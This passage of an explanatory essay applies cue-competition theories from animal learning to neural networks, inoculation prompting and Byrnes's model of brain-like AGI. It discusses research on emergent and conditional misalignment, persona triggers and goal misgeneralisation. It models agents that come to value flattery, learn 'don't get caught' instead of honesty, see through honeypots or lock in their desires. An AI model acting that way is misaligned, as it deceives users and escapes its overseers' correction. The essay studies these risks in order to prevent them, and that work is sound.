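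The theories disagree more about what happens after a cue has gained credit. In a standard temporal-difference model, the cue loses its value when the reward stops. In the backward-looking theory, the animal keeps the association and learns separately that rewards have become rare. This fits the finding that the mice's dopamine response outlasted their licking.

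## Do artificial neural networks show cue competition?

Some artificial neural networks are bound to show cue competition, because simple networks are trained with the delta rule, the counterpart of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In a network with a fixed list of input features and a single layer of adjustable weights, the weights correspond to associative strengths. If feature A already produces the right output, a new feature X that always appears with A gains no weight.

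Most modern networks have many layers. The early layers turn the input into features, the last layer combines them, and training changes all the layers at once. The argument above assumes fixed features, so it does not automatically apply to these networks.

### When the network learns its features

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network with several layers, still starts from the error at the output. But the change to each weight also depends on the weights between it and the output. In the simplest case, each cue reaches the output through two weights in a row, and the cue's strength is the product of the two. Each weight barely changes while the other is close to zero, so strong connections grow faster than weak ones.

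Suppose A and X both start with a strength of 0.01, A learns three times as fast as X, and the two always appear together. With fixed features, A ends at about 0.75 and X at 0.25. With two weights in series, A ends at about 0.95 and X at 0.05, so A overshadows X much more.

Learned features can also weaken competition. A network might learn to treat A and X together as a new pattern, as Pearce proposed for animals, so that only part of what it learned about A carries over. Or X might activate features that the network developed for A, so that the network predicts the outcome from X before any training with X. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a deep network shows blocking.

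Networks also differ in how much their features change during training. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) contrasts networks that adapt their features to the task with "lazy" ones, which behave almost as if their features were fixed. It suggests that features can keep improving long after performance has levelled off, which might explain why animals given extra training sometimes learn a reversed task faster.

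Competition also appears in a network with a more brain-like learning rule. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) simulates neurons with two compartments. One receives the outcome, and the other receives the cues, along with signals from other neurons. The connections to the second compartment change until it predicts the activity that the outcome causes in the first. Because this prediction combines everything that reaches the second compartment, the cues share one prediction error. A separate signal speeds up learning when the outcome is surprising. The network shows blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation without special tuning for each.

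### Conditioning within a prompt

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also learn without any change to their weights. If a prompt pairs invented words with meanings, the model can use those meanings later in the same prompt. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) compares this in-context learning to animal conditioning.

The comparison concerns *linear attention*, a family of alternatives to the standard attention layer. For each token (a word or part of one), a linear attention layer computes a key, k, and a value, v, and stores an association between them in a table of numbers, S. A later token supplies a query, which retrieves the values stored under similar keys. The key corresponds to the cue, the value to the outcome and the query to the cue at test.

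The variants differ in what they add to the table. Basic linear attention adds every pairing in full. A variant called DeltaNet first looks up what the key already retrieves, then adds only the difference:

change in S = βkᵀ(v − kS)

Here kS is the prediction, β is a learning rate, and kᵀ is the key written as a column. Multiplying by kᵀ spreads the change over the key's features. The update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a list of numbers as the outcome.

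| Attention rule | Matching model of conditioning | Does the rule itself produce blocking? | Blocking effect in trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Learning from pairings alone | No | 0.017 |
| RetNet | Pairings alone, with memories that fade | No | 0.040 |
| DeltaNet | Rescorla–Wagner | Yes | 0.103 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Rescorla–Wagner, with memories that fade | Yes | not reported |
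| Titans | Rescorla–Wagner, with momentum from past surprises | Yes | not reported |
| PH-attention | Pearce–Hall | Yes | 0.123 |
| Softmax attention (the standard kind) | No exact match | No | 0.014 |

The third column mostly follows from algebra. With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight earlier pairings with cue A, the DeltaNet rule removes 94% of the response to the added cue, as the Rescorla–Wagner model does. The 94% figure depends on representing the compound as the sum of its cues. When Qiao used overlapping cues and rescaled the compound to the same size as a single cue, blocking fell to 67%.

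The last column could have been different, because a trained model also learns how to turn tokens into keys, values and queries. Qiao trained small one- and two-layer models to recall random pairs of cues and outcomes, then ran a blocking experiment on them, which their training had not included. At the end, Qiao presented the blocked cue together with another cue that signalled a different outcome. If blocking had occurred, the model's answer should have been close to the other cue's outcome, and otherwise a mixture of the two outcomes.

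DeltaNet and PH-attention showed more blocking than the other rules. On a different measure, the direction of the model's output when given the blocked cue alone, DeltaNet scored 0.084 and linear attention scored 0.002. Neither measure is on the same scale as the 94% figure, so we can't tell how much of the rule's blocking remained after training. In the two-layer models, DeltaNet again showed more blocking, but one of its three runs accounted for much of its average.

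Qiao also reports overshadowing in every rule except softmax attention. When one cue was three times as salient as the other, the models responded about three times as strongly to the more salient cue. But this compares the weak cue with its partner, as Pavlov did. In the modern sense, overshadowing means that a cue gains less strength in a compound than it would alone. A rule that adds every pairing in full does not show this, because it gives the weak cue the same strength in both cases.

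DeltaNet also shares some of the Rescorla–Wagner model's failures. Qiao's trained models showed no spontaneous recovery after extinction, and the DeltaNet rule relearned an extinguished cue hardly faster than it learned a new one. Two-layer DeltaNet models at first seemed to recover about 8% of the response, but this fell to 0.3% once Qiao compared it with the response to a cue that had never appeared and tested only at sequence positions covered in training.

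Qiao's own design, PH-attention, keeps DeltaNet's error but adds a record of how large recent errors have been for each feature of the keys. A cue with a changeable outcome therefore has a higher learning rate than one with a constant outcome (1.75 times as high in one test). Qiao then built a task that mixed reliable and unreliable cues, where this should help. PH-attention scored 0.755 and DeltaNet 0.759, and the results rule out an advantage for PH-attention of more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Training had left the setting that controls the new mechanism close to zero, so the models hardly used it. Softmax attention, which has no counterpart among the conditioning models, did best at 0.805.

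Qiao stresses that the comparison applies only to associations formed within a context, not to the slow training that sets a model's weights. A DeltaNet model could show blocking within a prompt whatever happened during its training, and a softmax model could show none even if strong competition between features shaped its weights. To know which features a model will rely on across conversations, we need evidence about the weights.

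### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the network's errors fastest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Once the network fits the labels using one feature, little error remains, so the gradient for learning other features is small.

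Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in every training picture both the background and the animal's shape indicate the right answer. The network adds up the evidence for the correct animal to get a score, z, and turns it into a probability, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With cross-entropy, the usual training objective, the gradient that determines how much each weight changes is proportional to 1 − p. If the network has learned nothing, p is 0.5 and 1 − p is 0.5. If the background alone gives a score of 4, p is 0.982 and 1 − p is 0.018, so the gradient for the shape is about one twenty-eighth of what it would be if the network had learned nothing.

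The table follows the weight on the shape when both features are present in every picture and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Training steps with both features | Background already learned (weight of 4) | Both features new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 2.64 |

This resembles blocking, but the blocking is never complete. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the outcome supports a fixed total associative strength, so the error can reach zero. A classifier trained with cross-entropy can always become slightly more confident, so the shape's weight keeps growing. It is about 11% of the control value after 100 steps and 29% after 1,000, whereas this fraction would not change in the Rescorla–Wagner model.

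*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes, and at first it used both horizontal and vertical position. The experimenters then shifted the points slightly, so that horizontal position alone was just enough to separate the classes. The network now ignored vertical position and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common ways of preventing overfitting didn't change this. The network used both positions when the experimenters penalised large outputs, which stopped it from becoming very confident from one feature.

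The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the other. The network learns both features together, so the theorem is closer to overshadowing than to blocking. The theorem assumes a very wide network whose internal features barely change during training, which is when deep networks are most like a single layer.

### Shortcuts and misgeneralised goals

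In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Either half was enough to classify the image, but the networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when the experimenters randomised it. Since networks can learn to tell the vehicles apart when there are no digits, this looks like almost complete overshadowing. Researchers call the preference for the easier feature *simplicity bias*. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term *shortcut learning* for reliance on features that work in training but fail elsewhere.

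Agents trained by reward show a similar effect. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The coin and the end of the level had always coincided with reward, so training did not favour pursuing the coin over reaching the end.

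More varied training helps only if the exceptions are common enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still earn nearly the maximum average reward if situations that separate the two goals are rare. It proposes training on the situations with the most *regret*, which is the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. An ideal version of this method provably prevents the problem, but existing versions only reduce it.

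Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a blocking experiment. They trained agents to find an object in small mazes, where each object had a colour and a shape. Some agents had a single goal, and others got a second goal after three million steps of training on the first. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. The agents' preferences were consistent, although training had never required them to choose between the objects in these pairs. The researchers used some of the pairs to estimate a score for each object, and these scores predicted which object an agent favoured in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

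Sometimes the two goals shared a feature. For example, an agent might learn to find a red diamond and then a red cross, making red the trained cue and the cross shape the added cue. Agents valued the added feature much less than they would have if the goals had shared no feature. They also kept valuing features of the first goal that were missing from the second, as the Rescorla–Wagner model predicts for absent cues.

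Brown and Young relate these results to gradient starvation and to a loss of *plasticity*, the network's ability to keep learning. A general loss of plasticity should also affect agents whose two goals share no features, so it does not easily explain why sharing a feature matters.

They then built a simple model, partly inspired by Rescorla and Wagner, to predict an agent's preferences from its training. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises this sum towards a target, and the two features share the increase according to their salience. With the salience values that best fitted the agents' choices, the shape of a red cross gets about two thirds of the increase. If every feature starts at zero and training runs to completion, the model predicts that training on a red cross will bring the value of the cross shape to 0.25 of the target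 after earlier training on a red diamond, but to 0.65 after earlier training on a blue diamond.

A version of this model that ignored the order of training fitted the agents' behaviour almost as well (an error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the original and 0.368 for random guessing). Features still compete in that version, so the evidence for competition is stronger than the evidence for the order effects that distinguish blocking. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and tested one type of network on one type of task.

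### Prompts that reduce learning

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. The model may pick up unwanted habits along with the wanted ones. In 2025, two groups found that they could reduce this by asking the model for the unwanted habit during training, a method they called *inoculation prompting*.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the instruction for the test. This time the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

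Their explanation is much like Kamin's. The instruction already leads the model to predict Spanish answers, so they are less surprising and put less pressure on it to change its general behaviour. Irrelevant instructions should not have this effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure computer code, which can cause *emergent misalignment*, or harmful behaviour well beyond the training task. Instructions that described bad behaviour reduced the problem, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention bad behaviour did not.

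The other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions that draw out more of a habit before training prevent more of it afterwards. In four experiments, the correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The strongest correlation came from restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. Models told about this pattern during training relied on it less afterwards. In a fifth case, no instruction could make the untrained model show the habit, so the comparison was impossible.

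Wichers and colleagues also sketch a formula for how much of a habit training will add when the instruction is absent:

change = k × (level in the training examples − level the instruction already produces)

The part in brackets works like a prediction error. The factor k measures how well the change carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it, and in 32 measurements it was usually close to 1. In one case the instruction produced more of the habit than the training examples contained, and training then reduced it, much as in overexpectation.

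Two experiments come closer to the two stages of blocking. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, giving it one of these two instructions. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" was less effective at reducing the learning of capitals.

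Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained one adapter on the unwanted habit alone, froze it, trained a second adapter alongside it on examples containing both the wanted and the unwanted habit, and then removed the first. In a blocking experiment, the first adapter would be cue A, the second would be cue X, and removing the first would be the test of X alone. The method worked even for a cipher that no instruction could get the model to use. The training examples were in French disguised by the cipher, and the second adapter taught the model to speak French but did not reliably teach it the cipher. Across nine set-ups, adapters were better than the rival methods at suppressing unwanted habits while keeping wanted ones, but the uncertainty was large.

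### Where the comparison with blocking stops

Kamin's noise competed with a single added cue, but in inoculation prompting the instruction competes with everything else in the prompt and with the model's default behaviour. A closer animal parallel might be a tone that already predicts shock, which leaves a rat with little to learn about the chamber. A language model also understands what an instruction means, so it may treat the instruction as a reason for the behaviour, which would be more like the inferences people make in blocking tasks.

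The habit also comes back more easily than complete blocking would suggest. A blocked rat still fears the noise, so we should expect the original instruction to bring the habit back. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that quite different instructions could do so. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect before this training. So the model had learned something about misbehaving, even though ordinary tests barely detected it.

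In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in a format that triggered the persona. Inoculation usually brought this close to zero, but repeating the inoculation instruction, which was to adopt an unexpected character, raised it to nearly 100%. Even telling the model never to adopt one often brought the persona back. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and only instructions very similar to it brought the persona back.

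*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring a habit back after inoculated training. Prompts tended to do so when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during that training, and this similarity predicted the habit's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two habits in one family of models.

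Part of the effect may therefore come from context instead of competition, if the model learns to behave one way when the instruction is present and another way when it is absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on the prompt. Context alone cannot explain why irrelevant instructions work poorly, or why instructions that draw out more of a habit tend to prevent more of it. The two processes probably operate together. Riché and colleagues' adapters leave no instruction for the model to depend on. The simplest version produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did, but it also lost more of the wanted trait.

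## Which concept would a brain-like AGI come to value?

Steven Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like AGI would keep learning as long as it ran, and its designers would shape what it wanted mainly by deciding when it received reward. But a reward does not identify what earned it, so the system could credit the reward to any concept active at the time.

### How a thought gains value

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It supplies reward and controls reactions such as crying, but it has no concept of a colleague or a birthday cake. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge at birth and learns such concepts from experience.

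According to an article on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk, the learning and steering subsystems communicate through circuits that Byrnes calls *Thought Assessors*. These circuits receive signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem, and each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. One, the brain's value function, predicts how good or bad the current thought is.

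Byrnes thinks that, as a first approximation, credit goes to whichever thought is active when a reward arrives. A "thought" here means everything the agent has in mind at one moment, including what it sees, remembers and plans. When a reward is larger than predicted, the predictor strengthens its connections from the active concepts. If someone tries an unfamiliar cake and finds it delicious, the concept of eating that cake gains value. A plan to buy another one then becomes attractive because it activates the same concept.

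Timing complicates this a little. Someone who is punched in the back while thinking about a television programme should not end up dreading the programme. Byrnes suggests that the pain first pulls attention to the back, and that the brain assigns blame a moment later.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes this process from learning facts. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's world-model but not their desires. Facts can still change decisions, for example when someone learns that a plan leads to something they already want.

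The theory is still speculative. *Asterisk* calls it "far from validated in its details" but lists some findings that fit it. For instance, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations. This is roughly what we would expect if separate predictors had separate teaching signals. The theory may also be of little relevance to AI if AGI is developed from language models, which Byrnes doubts but many researchers expect.

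### Restricted inputs and "finders keepers"

Byrnes adds several qualifications to the basic rule, and two of them affect which concept gets credit. First, a predictor may not receive signals from every part of the world-model. If it receives only visual signals, it can credit only visual patterns, which has the same effect as assuming with certainty that nothing else is relevant. Byrnes calls such restrictions *priors* and suggests they could explain why rats readily connect sickness with tastes but not with sights and sounds. A well-chosen restriction speeds up learning. It might also benefit the whole system while making that predictor less accurate.

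Designers could try the same thing, perhaps by preventing the value function from receiving any signal about facial expressions. But the system learns its concepts from scratch, so they would first have to find where it represents expressions. They would also have to make sure that no other concept, such as the user's tone of voice, could stand in for facial expressions.

Second, credit assignment is what Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". Once the predictor can anticipate a reward, its error disappears and credit assignment stops. The first concept that predicts the reward well therefore tends to keep its value, even if another would have predicted the reward equally well. A better predictor can still replace it. Byrnes thinks this is related to blocking, but he does not work out how much value each concept would get or what happens when two concepts start together. Applying the Rescorla–Wagner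 model to his theory can yield predictions about both, but Byrnes has not made them himself.

### The user who looks pleased

Suppose designers want an assistant that helps people. They cannot write a rule that recognises help, so they install a detector that gives a reward of 1 whenever it registers a pleased user. The assistant has two relevant concepts, "the user looks pleased" and "the user was helped". It can see a smile but has to infer whether it helped, so let the first concept have a learning rate of 0.3 and the second 0.1. These rates are invented, since nobody knows what they would be in a real system.

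If both concepts are active at every reward, the model gives the following values:

| Earlier training | "The user looks pleased" | "The user was helped" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Eight rewards with only "pleased" active | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Eight rewards with only "helped" active | 0.32 | 0.68 |

In the second row, the eight early rewards leave an error of 0.7⁸, or about 0.058, and "helped" gains a quarter of that, or about 0.01. In the third row, the early rewards raise "helped" to 0.57 and leave an error of 0.43, and "helped" then gains a quarter of that error.

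All three agents assign a value of 1 to a plan that both helps and pleases the user, so their designers could not tell them apart while helping and pleasing occurred together. The agents differ when they must choose between a plan that only pleases the user, such as flattery, and one that only helps, such as fixing a fault the user will never notice. The first agent values the flattery three times as much as the repair, the second places almost no value on the repair, and the third prefers the repair.

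Value therefore comes in degrees. The first agent cares about helping, but less than it cares about pleasing. It would help without being noticed if flattery were unavailable or had some serious drawback.

Byrnes's terms for what can go wrong apply awkwardly to the third agent. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he uses *specification gaming* for cases where a reward function rewards behaviour its designers did not want, as this one rewards flattery. He uses *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where the learned value function departs from the reward function in new situations. The third agent has misgeneralised, because it values a repair that would earn no reward, yet this is what the designers hoped for. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug, who are acting on a learned value that conflicts with their own reward function.

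### Order

Either concept could plausibly come first. If early training consists of small talk, users may smile at jokes when nobody needs help, which would favor "smiling". "Helped" could come first if the agent worked on people's problems without seeing their faces, while the detector watched those faces through a separate camera.

A head start has a larger effect on the concept with the higher learning rate. "Pleased" needs only three rewards on its own at the start to end above 0.9, while "helped" needs 20. Four are enough to bring "helped" just past half of the total. Designers who wanted "helped", the less noticeable concept, to win would therefore have to start rewarding it on its own early and continue for some time.

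The prediction that concepts will compete is more secure than the prediction that order will matter. Blocking is hard to reproduce in animals, and Brown and Young found only weak evidence that order mattered in their maze-trained agents.

Byrnes also expects order to matter because an agent that understands its own learning may act to stop its desires from changing. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the desires it locks in would depend on which ones it had acquired by then, and therefore on details of its training and perhaps even on the random numbers used to initialise it. This could happen without blocking, because the agent would be protecting its early desires deliberately.

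### Salience

Byrnes explores a similar question in *Self-dialogue* (2025), a debate between an imaginary Optimist and Pessimist. The Pessimist describes a machine that hands out a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. People who use it want the cookies and do not care about clouds. The Optimist replies that if a device hidden in someone's brain stimulated their reward system whenever they looked at a wispy cloud, they would come to like looking at wispy clouds.

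Cue competition could explain the difference. The cookie is easy to notice and already predicts pleasure, so it should get most of the credit. With the hidden device, the sight of the cloud has no obvious competitor. But in the first story, a cloud that appears before the cookie also signals that one is coming, so temporal-difference learning predicts that people would be pleased to see the cloud. They would still ignore the clouds if they could take cookies straight from the machine.

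The assistant's detector corresponds to the hidden device. If a light came on whenever the detector registered a pleased user, the assistant might come to value the light. If nothing noticeable came between the smile and the reward, the smile and other imperfect signs would get the credit. The Optimist argues more generally that imperfect proxies become attractive when the true source of reward is not visible beforehand.

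The debate also considers whether the agent would come to want only the feeling of being rewarded, since that feeling accompanies every reward. The Pessimist acknowledges that the feeling comes *after* the reward and so cannot predict it. Krestovnikov's dog likewise learned nothing from an odour that came after the acid. An agent might still learn to value the feeling, for instance by imagining it while planning, but credit for the reward does not automatically go to the feeling instead of to everything that came before it.

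### Reliability

In the same dialogue, Byrnes points out that a concept does not have to predict reward perfectly to become attractive. For example, he often feels an urge to check whether people have liked his social media posts, although he usually finds nothing new. The Optimist can therefore argue that if helping usually leads to reward, the agent should come to like helping.

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a concept's value matches how often reward follows it only if no better predictor is active at the same time. Suppose the agent helps 100 users and is rewarded for the 90 who look pleased. If it pays no attention to how they look, the value of "helped" settles at about 0.9. If it represents both concepts, "pleased" predicts every reward and heads towards 1, while "helped" heads towards zero, even though reward follows helping equally often in both cases. Animals showed the same pattern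 in the relative validity experiment.

The Pessimist gives the Optimist a similar reply. Brownies have been delicious all your life, but you would not eat one that you knew was poisoned, because you have learned which features of the situation matter.

"Helped" loses part of its share to "pleased" only when it mispredicts reward in cases that "pleased" predicts correctly. If the detector instead missed one pleased user in ten at random, the two concepts would share a total of 0.9 in the same three-to-one ratio.

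### Learned attention

Mackintosh's theory predicts that the agent's early tasks will affect which kinds of concept it learns about quickly. If users' expressions had always been the best guide to reward, the agent should learn faster about new expressions too, as pigeons did with new colours after colour had been useful. If this doubled the learning rate of "pleased" to 0.6, "pleased" would end at 0.86 and "helped" at 0.14. Early tasks in which only the state of the user's problem predicted reward might have the opposite effect. If they swapped the two learning rates, the final values would also swap.

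Pearce and Hall's theory predicts that an agent will become slow to learn about a concept that has long predicted reward accurately. If the meaning of smiles changed, the agent would be slow to revise its opinion of them, at least until some surprising rewards restored its attention. It is hard to say whether this slowing or faster learning about good predictors would dominate in an AGI, because the human evidence is stronger for faster learning and the animal evidence is mixed.

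Byrnes's theory is compatible with something like Mackintosh's effect. According to *Asterisk*, a Thought Assessor keeps the inputs that help it predict, and weakens or ignores the rest. The difference between weakening and ignoring matters because a connection with a strength of zero can grow again as soon as there is an error, but one that the system has cut or stopped updating might never recover. If blocking caused the system to cut or stop updating the connection from "helped", that concept would be harder to restore than the Rescorla–Wagner model implies.

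### More than two concepts

A real thought would contain many more concepts, including the user's name, the room and the time of day. Suppose ten of these are active at every reward, each with a rate of 0.1. "Pleased" then ends at 0.21, "helped" at 0.07, and the ten incidental concepts share the remaining 0.71. The shares depend only on the ratios between the rates. (With hundreds of active concepts, the rates themselves would have to be much smaller. The rule becomes unstable if they add up to more than 2.)

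Most incidental concepts would lose their value as the agent met other users in other rooms, but those that stayed constant throughout training would keep it. An agent trained entirely by one company's staff might therefore place some value on the company's involvement, and nobody would find out until the agent worked outside the company.

An AGI with several value functions could also divide credit among concepts differently. Byrnes suggests giving an AGI separate innate drives, such as curiosity and altruism, with a value function for each. A concept blocked in one value function could still gain value in another. For example, designers could add a second reward, given whenever an automatic check confirms that the user's problem was solved. In the value function for this reward, "pleased" would have no head start, and "helped" might predict the reward better. But the check would have its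 own flaws, and concepts related to passing it would compete with "helped".

### Honesty, or not getting caught

Some researchers hope that the desires designers want to instil are simpler than the unwanted ones, so an agent will learn them first. Byrnes attributes a version of this idea to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. On this view, further training gradually fits the agent to flaws in the reward function, and standard methods for preventing overfitting could help.

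Byrnes's counterexample in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is honesty. He doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", because both require the agent to keep track of what another person believes. He is also fairly sure that the agent would learn the second first, since getting caught immediately and visibly annoys the other person. If so, stopping training early would not help, because the agent would be learning the wrong concept from the start.

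In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes adds an argument about reliability for reward functions that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Such a function can punish only the deception it detects, so it reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently but "follow the rules" inconsistently. Simplicity might break a tie between the two, he argues, but here the evidence favours the rule with the exception. Existing programs already learn similar exceptions, for example that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

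Cue competition supports much of this. Suppose the concept "I was caught" has a learning rate of 0.3, "I misled someone" has a learning rate of 0.1, and being caught brings a punishment of −1. If the agent is caught every time, their values settle at −0.75 and −0.25, so the agent keeps some aversion to misleading people even when it doesn't expect to be caught. But if some lies go unpunished, the value of "caught" moves towards −1 and that of "misled" towards zero. "Misled" could become positive if undetected lies tend to bring rewards.

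The claim about order needs an extra assumption. To block another concept, a concept must come to *predict punishment* first, not just enter the world-model first. If an agent learned about both lying and getting caught by observing people, before anyone punished it, neither concept would start out associated with punishment. Neither could then block the other at the outset, though salience and reliability could still favour "caught".

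Byrnes also doubts that *honeypots*, fake opportunities to misbehave set up to catch and punish the agent, would help. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times. If a riot left the gates open and the guards gone, the prisoner would still leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but did not stop him wanting to be free. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, once "caught" fully predicts the punishment, further honeypots produce no prediction error and so do not change the value of "misled", just as extra compound trials did not undo blocking in Kamin's rats.

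Temporal-difference learning gives a less pessimistic answer. An agent that expected to get away with a lie has a negative prediction error when it notices that it has been caught, before the punishment arrives. The plan to lie was active just before this error, so it should lose value. Honeypots could therefore make the agent more averse to lying in situations where lying seems safe. The effect would fade if the agent learned to distinguish honeypots from real opportunities, which Byrnes expects very capable systems to do.

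### How far do concepts behave like cues?

Kamin's noise and light had little in common, started at the same time, and came on when he chose. An agent's concepts differ in all three ways, and each difference changes the predictions.

The concepts "the user looks pleased" and "the user was helped" overlap, since both involve the user and a conversation that went well. We can model this by giving each concept a part of its own and a part it shares with the other. The shared part has a rate of 0.05, the rest of "pleased" 0.25 and the rest of "helped" 0.05, so each concept has the same total rate as before. Without earlier training, thinking of "helped" alone produces a value of 0.29. If the agent first gets eight rewards with only "pleased" active, the value is 0.17, compared with 0.01 in the model without overlap. Blocking is much weaker because some of what the agent learned about "pleased"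 carries over to "helped" through the shared part.

This benefit may not last. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers an animal that dislikes the sight of a big spider and closes its eyes. The thought of a spider nearby resembles the sight of one, so at first it is unpleasant too. But if the innate reward function responds only to visible spiders, the animal will eventually learn the difference and feel fine with its eyes closed. In the same way, "helped" would lose its borrowed value once the agent had enough experience of helping without reward.

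The agent usually helps before the user looks pleased, so in temporal-difference learning the thought "helped" can gain value from the thought "pleased". If "helped" ended when "pleased" began, then with a discount factor of 0.9, "pleased" would end up with a value of 1 and "helped" with a value of 0.9. Earlier training with "pleased" would then speed up learning about "helped", which is the opposite of blocking.

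If the agent were still thinking about having helped when the user smiled, the two concepts would overlap in time and compete. The model would then give 0.9 to "helped" and only 0.1 to "pleased", regardless of their learning rates or which came first in training. "Helped" predicts the reward sooner, so the smile adds little to the prediction. Kamin's rats likewise learned about a light that began well before a noise they already feared, though more slowly than usual.

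Flattery also comes before the smile and would gain just as much value by the same route, so this result is less reassuring for designers than it looks. The agent may also think of both concepts at once when it plans, as in "I'll fix this and she'll be delighted". Which calculation applies depends on how long a concept stays eligible for credit after it becomes active. In the brain, that time seems to vary, since animals can associate sickness with something they tasted hours earlier.

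A rat cannot decide whether the light comes on, but an agent has some control over what it thinks about. Even if every pleased user really has been helped, the agent may sometimes think only about the smile when the reward arrives. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, "helped" loses about 7.5% of its remaining value each time this happens, once later rewards with both concepts active have brought their combined value back to 1. After nine such occasions it has lost about half its value, and with enough of them its value approaches zero.

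A preference for one concept could reinforce itself. In Byrnes's theory, a thought that seems good tends to persist, while one that seems bad gives way to another. An agent that already liked smiles would think about them more, so the smile concept would more often be active when reward arrived. But both concepts could gain value if the agent sometimes thought of each one alone. If a third of the rewards came while the agent was thinking only of the smile, a third while thinking only of the help, and a third while thinking of both, each concept would end with a value of about 0.67.

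Byrnes thinks people have no direct control over credit assignment, but can influence it by thinking the right thing at the right time. An agent that wanted to keep caring about help might therefore make a habit of thinking about it. The Pessimist in *Self-dialogue* doubts that such habits would last when reward depends only on behaviour. If an agent earns a reward for saying something it fully believes, it will eventually say something it is 95% sure of, then 90%, and earn the same reward. In cue-competition terms, these small lapses would be trials that reward the statement without full sincerity, so over time the value would attach to the statement and not to the sincerity behind it.

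A capable agent could infer that the detector causes the reward. People and perhaps rats seem to use causal reasoning in blocking experiments. An agent that reasoned this way might discount both smiles and help as soon as it understood the detector.

Byrnes's theory suggests that a person can understand what causes a feeling without coming to value that cause. Byrnes has read about how cocaine acts on the brain and is confident that it would feel intense, but the thought of taking it mostly doesn't appeal to him. The Optimist points out that someone who learned about the hidden device in the cloud story would not immediately stop wanting to look at clouds. The Pessimist replies with the example of a smoker who learns, with complete certainty, that e-cigarettes are just as satisfying, cheaper and healthier. The smoker would agree to switch permanently, despite still feeling an urge at the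 sight of the old brand. So knowledge can change a person's decision without first changing what they find attractive, provided that it reveals a better way to get something they already value.

One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thinks reasoning can also change the values themselves, and gives the example of utilitarian concern for all sentient beings. Few people felt this concern before the 18th century. People reasoned their way to it, and some who have lived with the idea long enough now feel it strongly. If an AGI could do the same, the value it gave to "helped" might depend as much on its later reflection as on how it first divided the credit.

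The order in which the agent learns these concepts could still matter. Suppose "pleased" and "helped" already predict the reward fully when the agent discovers the detector. The new concept, "the detector registers a pleased user", is closest to the true cause, but it gains no value while it coincides with the other two, because there is no prediction error to learn from. This blocking would protect the agent's earlier values, including any value it gave to helping, until the detector made a mistake that the agent noticed.

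## Would later experience correct a wrongly credited concept?

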